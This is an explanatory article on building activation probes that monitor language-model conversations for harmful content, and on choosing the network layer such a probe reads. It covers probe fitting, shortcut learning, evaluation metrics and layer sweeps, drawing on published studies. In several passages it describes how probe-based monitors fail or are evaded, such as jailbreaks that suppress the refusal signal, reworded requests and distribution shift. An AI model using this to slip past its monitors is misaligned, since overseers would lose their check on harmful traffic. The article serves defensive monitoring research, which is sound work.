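# Choosing which network layer an activation probe reads when it monitors for harmful content

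## What an activation probe reads and how its performance is measured

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal numbers, called activations, rather than the words that an ordinary text classifier takes. Companies that run large language models use such probes to watch for harmful conversations, such as those where a user wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Engineers train the probe on conversations labeled "harmful" or "harmless" without changing the language model. The probe then gives each new conversation a score.

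A large model computes its activations (internal numbers) in dozens of successive layers, and a probe usually reads only one. Developers can choose the layer by trying every one and keeping the best, but which layer is best depends on the performance measure and the test inputs. A probe that separates harmful from harmless text almost perfectly in curated data can still miss a good deal of harmful content in use.

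### From text to one vector per token per layer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes these tokens. An embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part (a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately). An unembedding step turns the final vector into scores for every possible next token. One block, with both its parts, counts as one layer.

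Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector for token t after layer ℓ, and u(k, t) is whatever layer k added, then

h(ℓ, t) = h(0, t) + u(1, t) + u(2, t) + … + u(ℓ, t)

where h(0, t) is the embedding. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that kind of clearing out.

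Tokens exchange information only through attention, which copies material from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current one. In the request "On this server, how do I kill the process?", the embedding of "kill" is the same as it would be in a death threat. After some attention, the vector at "kill" can also reflect "server", but not "process", which comes later. The vector at "process" can include information from the whole request.

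Reading layer ℓ of a model with L layers means copying the vector h(ℓ, t) for each token t of a conversation while the model runs. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each vector contains 8,192 numbers. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 8 million numbers at each layer and about 655 million across all 80.

Software libraries number layers differently. In Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documentation, the list of hidden states starts with the embedding output, followed by one entry per layer, for a total of L + 1. Entry ℓ is therefore the output of layer ℓ, counting layers from 1. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* numbers blocks from 0 and lists separate access points for the residual stream into and out of each block, so the same vectors are the output of block ℓ − 1. Some models also normalise the last hidden state before returning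 it, so it is no longer the raw sum. An off-by-one error may matter little in a chart that compares layers. It matters more if engineers train a probe under one numbering and deploy it under the other, because the probe then scores vectors from a layer it was not trained on.

### The linear probe and its two common fits

The simplest probe is linear:

s = w·h + b, and p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

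Here h is an activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so w acts as a direction, and the score s grows as h lies further along it. The sigmoid σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. A conversation has many tokens, so a pooling rule, such as taking the mean, must also combine many values into one. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe has 8,192 weights and one bias, for a total of 8,193 numbers.

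Logistic regression finds w and b by minimising the cross-entropy over the training examples. For an example with label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, this loss is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The loss is close to zero when the probe's output p is close to the label, and it grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label. Minimizing this loss is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

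The other common way to fit the probe, the difference of class means, computes w and b directly, without a search. It averages the harmful activations to get μ₁ and the harmless ones to get μ₀, then sets w = μ₁ − μ₀. Setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how a difference-of-means probe and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose that the first coordinate rises with both chemistry and harmful intent, while the second tracks how much chemistry a conversation contains. If the class means are (4, 4) for harmful conversations and (2, 4) for harmless ones, the difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 0) and b = −6. Logistic regression finds a direction close to (2, −1).

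| Invented training example | h | Score with class means: w = (2, 0), b = −6 | Score with logistic regression: w = (2, −1), b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, little chemistry | (3, 2) | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful, much chemistry | (5, 6) | +4 | +2 |
| Harmless, little chemistry | (1, 2) | −4 | −2 |
| Harmless, much chemistry | (3, 6) | 0 | −2 |

The class-means probe leaves two of the four examples exactly on the boundary. The logistic probe subtracts the chemistry component and classifies all four correctly, giving a probability of harm of 0.88 for the harmful pair and 0.12 for the harmless pair. A new conversation at (4, 7) scores +2 on the first probe and −1 on the second, so the two probes would classify it differently.

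Those values of p may be poor probabilities even when they rank conversations well. Once a direction separates the training data perfectly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, so their size has to be set by a penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. To find the cases on which their probe was least certain, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, took those nearest the median score rather than those nearest 0.5, because the calibration was imperfect.

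Class means are a reasonable choice when training data are scarce, even though logistic regression does better in the toy example, because they can't be adjusted to fit individual examples. In 8,192 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate any 8,193 points in general position, even if their labels are random. With fewer training conversations than that, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that a probe will work on new conversations. Performance on held-out examples is the better measure for both methods.

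### How a diagnostic tool became a monitor

Alain and Bengio introduced probes to understand neural networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many points in image-recognition networks, and prevented the probes' training from changing the networks themselves. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many locations at once. About a decade later, companies run much the same kind of probe on live traffic. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and Anthropic runs one ahead of its more compute-intensive safety classifiers.

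The main reason to use a probe is that it adds little computation. The model already computes its activations to write an answer, and the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token. A second language model that checks the same conversation has to process all of the text again. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. Their best probe, which is slightly more elaborate than a plain linear one, needs about 16,000, or about a million times fewer.

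Anthropic's figures for its own models also suggest that probes add little overhead. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts the overhead of using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 25%, compared with 0.1% for a probe. The 0.1% figure is only illustrative, because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. For a complete system, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of 23.7% for the first version, which had no probe, and roughly 1% for its successor, a cascade in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

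All of these savings apply in full only if whoever does the monitoring also runs the model. Someone who has only the text of the conversations would have to run a model over it to get activations, which would eliminate most of the savings.

### Why depth matters

On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, Alain and Bengio found that the error of their linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The error fell even though no layer can add information about the photograph. By the data processing inequality, a layer's output holds at most as much information about the original as its input did. Their explanation is that a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information, rather than whether the information is present. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes.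 The bytes hold more information, but a person would recognize the lion much faster from the picture.

In a language model, the inequality still holds for the vectors of all the tokens together, but a single token's vector can gain information because attention brings it in from other tokens. This suggests a rough picture of how the layers differ. In the early layers, a vector mostly reflects its own word, so a probe there works much like a list of suspicious words. In the middle layers, the vectors combine context, so "kill" can have very different vectors near "server" and near a person's name. In the final layers, the model prepares its next token. The unembedding step must compute the scores for that token from the last vector by a linear operation, but nothing in next-token training requires the harmfulness of the request to stay equally easy to extract.

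The evidence for this rule of thumb is patchy. The steady improvement in ResNet-50 may not carry over to language models, because ResNet-50 had trained on the same labels that the probes were predicting, and a language model has not. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to spot high-stakes conversations (those that might lead to significant harm), and found that accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly. But Cunningham and colleagues mention early experiments in which the quality of linear probes stayed high through the final layer. Both results are compatible with a residual stream, in which later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote but don't have to. The results come from different models, concepts and data, so neither gives much guidance on which layer will be best in a third model.

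### Threshold, recall and false positive rate

The monitor flags every conversation whose score p is above a chosen threshold τ. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful and 900 harmless conversations, and the probe sorts them as follows at that threshold (all numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the probe flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate, also called the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the probe flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 98.1%. High accuracy can be misleading, because a monitor that never flags anything would have 90% accuracy on the same test.

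Lowering τ can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduce them. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table gives only one point on the curve, which is consistent with any AUROC from 0.891 to 0.999.

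A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as a monitor. For example, a probe that scores 5% of harmless conversations above every harmful one, and the rest below every harmful one, has an AUROC of 0.95. But keeping the false positive rate to 1% requires a threshold so high that only some of those top-scoring harmless conversations exceed it, so recall is zero. This is why people who build monitors prefer to quote recall at a fixed false positive rate. In the table, recall is 90% at a 1% false positive rate.

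Real probes show the same gap, though a smaller one. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets quite unlike their training data, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Recall at a single false positive rate is also noisy, because only nine harmless conversations in the invented test set determine where the 1% threshold falls. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the low rates far more weight than the ordinary AUROC does.

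### Base rate and distribution shift

The base rate is the share of live traffic that is harmful. In the invented test set, one conversation in ten is harmful, but the share in real traffic is usually much lower; Cunningham and colleagues assume it is negligible. If the same probe runs with the same threshold on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, its recall and false positive rate don't change. It catches 90 of the harmful conversations but also flags 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct, compared with ten in eleven on the test set.

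Distribution shift can change a probe's recall even when the threshold stays the same. It is any difference between the data engineers trained the probe on and the data it later runs on, such as longer conversations, other languages or disguised requests. For example, if users start presenting harmful requests as fiction, a probe that used to flag 90 out of 100 might flag only 40. Its recall would then be 40%, but rerunning the old test set would still give 90%. Kramár and colleagues identify this kind of failure as a key unsolved problem for probes in production.

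## Building the labelled data and checking what the probe learns from it

A probe learns whatever best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training data. If all the harmful examples are short commands and all the harmless ones are long emails, every layer that reflects length will score very well in a layer sweep. The data therefore need checking before the sweep, starting with what the label means.

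### Four things that "harmful" can mean

The label can mark a harmful topic, a harmful request, a harmful answer or the model's own tendency to refuse. People using public datasets rarely have to choose, because several of these usually occur in the same example. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions, for instance, is on a dangerous topic, asks for something harmful and gets a refusal. In live traffic these properties can occur separately, and a probe trained to detect one can miss another.

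| What the label marks | Typical training data | What the probe can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful topic | Chats about weapons or drugs against chats about cooking or travel | A request for a friendly letter that tricks a pensioner into giving her bank details |
| Harmful request | Users' messages without the replies | A vague question about cleaning products that the model answers with a recipe for toxic gas |
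| Harmful answer | Replies with dangerous content against ordinary replies | A request for a tutorial on manipulating people that gets a reply about magic tricks |
| The model's refusal | Requests that the model declined against requests that it answered | A disguised request for malware that the model answers in full |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reply about magic tricks, which Llama 2 actually gave when part of its usual prompt format was removed. Whether a monitor should flag that conversation depends on its purpose. If the monitor is meant to find users seeking help with an attack, the request matters even when the answer is useless to them. A monitor meant to keep dangerous instructions from reaching anyone has to assess the answer, which usually has to be read together with the question.

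Refusal labels are easy to collect, because an engineer only has to run the model on many requests and record which ones it declines. But a probe trained on these labels is weakest on harmful requests that the model complies with, which is where a monitor is most useful. The probe also learns the model's mistakes. For example, Llama 3 refused the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is a strategy for trading financial options.

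### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A team that labels requests correctly can still end up with a probe that detects refusal instead of harmfulness, because the two are separate signals and the training set may not separate them. Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this separation in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after a user's message to mark where the message ends and the model's turn begins. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the message with activations at the last of these fixed tokens.

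At both positions, they averaged the activations of harmful requests the model had refused and, separately, of harmless requests it had accepted. They then compared these averages with the activations of harmful requests it had accepted and harmless requests it had refused. At the end of the message, the accepted harmful requests lay closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless ones lay closer to the harmless average. At the last fixed token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

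A second experiment tested whether these directions affect what the model does. The researchers took the difference between the two averages at each position and added it to the model's activations while it ran, a technique called steering. Both directions could make the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals did little to distinguish them. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as one would expect if that direction mainly encodes declining.

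The token position a probe reads affects what it learns from the labels. If the training set contains only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, harmfulness and refusal both match the labels perfectly, and a probe that reads the last fixed token will probably pick up refusal. The remedy is to include harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and to test on them separately.

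The difference shows up with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, although persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. They built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness averages across all layers. It caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. On plainly worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted, it did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3 (54.6% against 59.4%). Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and note that it may not carry over to larger models.

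Latent Guard also had trouble with unfamiliar data. It used 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, mostly clear instructions. OpenAI's moderation dataset consists largely of other kinds of text, and the Qwen2 version caught only 39.5% of the hateful texts in it. Adding 50 sexual texts from the same dataset raised that to 91.9%, which suggests that the detector had been missing the dataset's style more than the topic. The published scores for this test cover only harmful texts, so they can't rule out that the detector had begun to treat the dataset's style as a sign of harm.

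### How shortcuts enter

Probes usually learn shortcuts because the harmful and harmless examples come from different sources. Harmful examples tend to come from safety benchmarks, which are full of short imperative requests. Harmless examples come from general instruction datasets, trivia questions or office email. The two groups differ in vocabulary, length, punctuation and format, and any of these can predict the label. Training does not favour detecting harmful content over using an easier cue that predicts the label equally well.

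In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token at the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each time using one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same two datasets, but the probes caught only 0% to 43% of requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two harmful datasets they had not been trained on. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B classified nearly everything from new datasets as harmless, catching 0.4% of AdvBench while correctly classifying 94.6% of a new harmless dataset.

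Those figures for unseen data all use a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the harmful requests still scored somewhat higher than the harmless ones. Training on a single pair of datasets is also close to a worst case. But Wang and colleagues also tested what the probes had learned, and three of their tests are worth copying.

They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same data. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Word and phrase counts are therefore enough for high held-out accuracy on these datasets.

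Next, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these "cleaned" requests as harmful, depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned requests so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the originals, most of these errors disappeared. The table gives the results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training data.

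| Model | Accuracy on the original data | On cleaned requests | On cleaned and reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The low scores on cleaned requests are strong evidence that phrasing alone can trigger a flag. The recovery after rewording is weaker evidence, because the reworded requests were all harmless. A probe would pass that test if it labelled everything unfamiliar as harmless, and the AdvBench results suggest that these probes tended to do so. Rewording the harmful requests as well would have shown whether the probes could still detect harmful content.

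The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words but are innocent, such as how to kill a Python process. Their output therefore depended on single trigger words as well as sentence patterns.

Changing the layer did little to help. With AdvBench as the unseen data, Wang and colleagues' probes at the first, middle and last layers of Llama-3.1-8B detected 23%, 32% and 42% of requests. On the Gemma and Qwen models the middle layer did best, at 38% and 46%. More flexible classifiers failed in much the same way, as did probes on models without safety training. When the researchers asked the models directly whether each request was safe, at least 96.5% of their answers were correct on the four datasets tested. The models could evidently identify harmful requests, but the probes could fit their training data without using that information.

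### Leaving out one source at a time

Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled examples at random into, say, five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth. Every dataset then appears in both the training and test data, so a shortcut that works in training works just as well in the test. In a leave-one-source-out test, the engineer instead trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once.

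*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, code or web results that the model has to process. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with one source left out. Across four models from three families, this gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

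Average detection rates hide most of the probes' poor results on particular datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench after training on all the other datasets, far more than Wang and colleagues' probes caught after training on a single pair of datasets. It caught only 42.8% of HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in software tools' output, it caught 98.9%, but the same method on a small Qwen model caught none.

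Shortcuts seem to be the obvious explanation. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those 11 was enough to know the label. A linear classifier identified an example's source dataset from the raw activations with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.6% when the classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

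But the evidence that shortcuts cause the gap is weaker than this suggests. Fomin found that 14 of the probe's 50 most important features had weights that collapsed or changed sign when one dataset was left out. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 point, so he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The result doesn't rule this out either, because he attributes the small change to other features taking over the role of those removed.

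When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets from the raw activations, accuracy on left-out sources fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. If source and harmfulness were cleanly separable, removing the source information should have improved accuracy, so some of the directions that identify a dataset seem to contain information about harm too. He tried six other standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training against a classifier that predicts the source, but none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

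There are at least two other explanations for part of the gap. One is that the left-out data can differ from the training data in substance as well as style. Fomin's "harmful" label covers several quite different things, and after the merger only one dataset contained password extraction. When that dataset is left out, the probe is tested on a kind of attack it has never seen, which would be hard even for a probe that had learned no shortcuts.

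The other is an artefact of pooling. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the combined AUROC ranks all those scores together. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the combined figure falls even when each probe ranks its own examples well. In ordinary cross-validation the five probes are nearly identical, so this has little effect. Some of the 8 to 16 points may therefore reflect shifted scores rather than lost information. Shifted scores are still a problem for a monitor with a single threshold, but they need a different fix.

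### Harmful directions that differ by source

In a later study, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) changed the model's input rather than the probe's training. They appended a short instruction to the user's message and read the activations at the instruction's last token. Their preferred instruction is 29 tokens long and tells the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never has to follow it. The operator appends the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's stored computations, reads the probe and discards the copy, so the user gets the same answer as they would without the instruction.

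They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using 13 datasets, nine of which contained harmful examples. Each time, they left one dataset out of training and ranked its harmful examples against a fixed pool of harmless ones, which avoids much of the difficulty with pooled scores. To find which part of the instruction mattered, they compared several versions, including an unrelated fact about the ocean and a request to classify the message as "A" or "B" without explaining what either letter meant. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with appending nothing.

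| Appended text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The gain reached almost 4 points on Llama, and the instruction that names the real classes helped on 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model to classify at all seems to matter more than which classes the instruction names, because asking it to choose "A or B" did about as well on Llama and Gemma. On Llama, however, asking it to classify the message's grammar added 2.0 points, while asking it to classify the length subtracted 1.6. Probes that pool many tokens also improved in most cases, and on Gemma the gain was nearly the same at a second late layer.

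Naming the real classes made a bigger difference to recall at a 1% false positive rate. On Llama, it raised average recall over the nine datasets from about 31% to 51%, whereas the "A or B" version lowered recall by 8 points. Naming the classes raised recall from about 18% to 42% on Gemma, but by only 4.5 points on Qwen, about as much as a neutral instruction did. David and Fomin treat the direction of these changes as more reliable than their size. The datasets consist of single chat messages, so the results may not hold for long conversations or tool output.

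To see why the instruction helped, they computed a difference-of-means direction for each source. In Gemma, the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with a classification instruction (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction). They also combined all sources but one into a single direction and tested it on the source left out. Appending any text, including the fact about the ocean, raised its AUROC on Gemma from 0.74 to about 0.93.

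A simplified model shows what a cosine of 0.18 implies. Suppose that the direction for source s is

d(s) = v + e(s)

where v is common to all sources and e(s) is peculiar to one. If the peculiar parts all have the same length and are at right angles to v and to each other, the cosine between any two sources is

|v|² / (|v|² + |e|²)

A cosine of 0.18 then means that the source-specific part is about twice as long as the shared part, v, and a cosine of 0.90 means that it is about a third as long. Averaging over k sources preserves v and divides the length of the source-specific part by √k. Using eight sources instead of one would raise the cosine with a ninth from 0.18 to about 0.34, but adding more sources could not raise it above about 0.42. On these assumptions, collecting more sources helps, with diminishing returns, and changing where or how the probe reads can help more.

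Still, the figures of 0.74 and 0.93 describe a difference-of-means direction, not the trained probe. The logistic probe on Gemma already averaged about 0.92 on left-out sources with nothing appended. Logistic regression can give little weight to directions that vary between sources, as it did with the chemistry in the earlier invented example. Scattered directions are therefore mainly a reason to be careful with class means. They also can't fully explain the gains, because Llama's probe gained the most even though its transfer figure was already 0.93 without any instruction.

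A common direction doesn't necessarily represent harmfulness, either. David and Fomin compared every source with the same pool of harmless chats, so anything peculiar to that pool would show up in all the directions. They don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

Some of the scatter probably reflects real variety in what "harmful" covers. Zhao and colleagues used a single dataset to compute separate harmfulness directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. When they tried to make the model treat hateful or violent requests as harmless, the direction from that category worked on all of the requests, but the direction from political campaigning worked on only 32%. A probe trained on one kind of harm can therefore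 be expected to transfer only partly to other kinds, even if the format is identical. Training data need several categories of harm and several sources for each, ideally with harmless examples from every source.

### Checks before any layer sweep

The following checks need only one layer near the middle of the network, and they take little compute with a linear probe. Running them before the layer sweep matters because a sweep over flawed data will still produce a best layer, which may just be the one where the shortcut is easiest to read.

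It helps to compare the probe with two baselines trained on the same splits, a naive Bayes or logistic classifier on word counts and another on length alone. If the word-count classifier scores about as well as the probe on held-out examples, the test is too easy to show what the activations add, though this doesn't prove that the probe relies on words. Comparing them on a source left out of training is more useful, because a probe that clearly beats the word-count classifier there must be using something that generalises better than vocabulary. If the length classifier does well, the easiest fix is to sample harmful and harmless examples of similar length.

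A matched pair consists of a harmful request and a version made harmless by changing as few words as possible, as Wang and colleagues did. The harmless version is a hard negative, meaning a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. Two useful measures are the share of pairs in which the probe scores the harmful version higher and the probe's false positive rate on the harmless versions.

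If the harmful version scores higher only about half the time, the probe is responding mostly to the sentence pattern. If it nearly always scores higher but both versions are above the threshold, the probe does detect the content, and the pattern is raising both scores. Adding other pairs to the training data may then be enough. Some indirect evidence supports this. Latent Guard's harmless examples included XSTest questions that the model had answered, and it correctly cleared 91.6% of the XSTest questions that Qwen2 had refused and 78.5% of those that Llama 3 had refused. Wang and colleagues' probes had no such examples in training and flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest. The two studies also differ in models and token positions, so hard negatives may not explain the whole difference.

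A person needs to read the pairs, because automatic substitution can produce strange English and a probe could learn to classify strange English as harmless. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' sample replacements turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

Harmful and harmless examples should both be paraphrased with the same tool, so that the probe can't use the tool's style to tell them apart. If recall and the false positive rate barely change, the probe doesn't depend much on exact phrasing. If recall falls sharply while the false positive rate stays low, the probe is classifying unfamiliar wording as harmless, so the low false positive rate doesn't show that it can tell harmless content from harmful. If the false positive rate rises, something in the new wording resembles the harmful training examples.

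The simplest shuffled-label check gives every conversation a random label and retrains the probe. Training accuracy may still be perfect, but held-out AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, related examples are probably in both the training and held-out sets, such as two excerpts from one conversation that share its random label.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more structured version, called control tasks, for probes that identify parts of speech. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small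 neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5.

Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer looks best. On ELMo, an older language model, linear probes were slightly more accurate at the first layer than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%), so choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the first. But selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are simply easier to identify at the first layer.

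A monitor's controls need to rule out the possibility that the probe is only recognising which source an example came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control that can be adapted for this. Its probes could have succeeded by recognising where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so one of its controls shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position. For a monitor, the labels can be shuffled within each source instead. Every source then keeps its share of harmful examples, and a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which sources are mostly harmful.

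Take an invented case with two sources of equal size, one 90% harmful and the other 10%. A classifier that knows nothing but the source has an AUROC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

where the second term counts ties as half. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the real labels is then only 0.05 better than one that ignores the content. And if every source is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, shuffling within sources changes no labels at all. The two scores are identical, and no analysis of that dataset can separate harmfulness from source. It needs mixed sources.

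A small difference between the real and shuffled scores, known as low selectivity, is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the probe used spurious features (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this kind of control because giving each word a random tag creates an unnatural task, for which the ideal model is a pure memoriser. Shuffling labels within sources partly avoids this objection, because the examples stay the same and the control measures a shortcut that real probes could take.

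Data splits should be grouped by source, so that everything derived from one example stays on the same side, including its matched partner, its paraphrases and other excerpts from the same conversation. The leave-one-source-out test comes next, with a separate result for each source.

A leave-one-source-out test may need to leave out similar datasets together. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, average accuracy on the two was 71.1%, but it dropped to 44.6% when he left out both, because training on either one had helped the probe recognise the other. Conversely, the test can be too pessimistic if the left-out dataset looks nothing like the traffic the monitor will see.

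If scores fall on nearly every left-out source, the probe depends on the particular datasets it trained on, and improving the data should come before changing the layer. If they fall on only one, the misses are worth reading by hand, because the cause may be an unfamiliar format, a new kind of harm or a different definition of "harmful". A source with a high AUROC but low recall has a threshold problem. A different read layer is an obvious thing to try next only when AUROC and recall are both low and the training data cover that kind of example.

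## Running a layer sweep and picking a layer from it

A layer sweep trains the same type of probe at every candidate layer and compares the scores. Once the activations are saved to disk, this takes little computing power. It is harder to judge how much weight to give the top-scoring layer's lead over the others.

### The procedure

1. Cache the activations. Run the language model once over every labelled conversation, with the chat format, system prompt and numerical precision it will have in deployment, and save its activations at every candidate layer.
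2. Fix the token position and the pooling rule, so that only the layer varies from one probe to the next.
3. Train the same regularised probe at each layer, meaning one with the same penalty on large weights. Standardise the activations first, so that each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training examples.
4. Score each layer by grouped cross-validation, which keeps related examples in the same part, or fold, of the data.
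5. Plot the average score against depth, with error bars.
6. Choose a layer by a rule written down before the sweep.
7. Confirm its score on data that played no part in the choice.

Doing the first two steps together saves storage. At two bytes per number, the activations of a 1,000-token conversation take up about 1.3 gigabytes across all layers of Llama-3.3-70B, so 10,000 such conversations would fill 13 terabytes. Saving only the last token's vector, or the mean over all tokens, cuts that to 13 gigabytes. This doesn't work for an attention probe, which needs every token's vector because it learns during training how much weight to give each token. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer with an early probe design and then trained all their probes at that layer, including an attention probe. Their datasets and cached activations took up 414 gigabytes, which cost less than $10 a month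 to store.

Choosing the layer with one kind of probe and deploying another saves effort, but the two may work best at different layers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief). They chose layers by sweeping with difference-of-means probes, which are quick to compute, and then evaluated logistic and attention probes at those layers. They acknowledge that this slightly favours difference of means in the comparison.

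The layer where the classes are most separated can be far from the layer where a probe performs best. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes to recognise social media posts about self-harm. On one of their datasets, the gap between the class means, relative to the spread within each class, was widest at layer 14 of the 28 in Llama 3.2-3B, but the AUROC of a logistic probe kept rising until layer 27.

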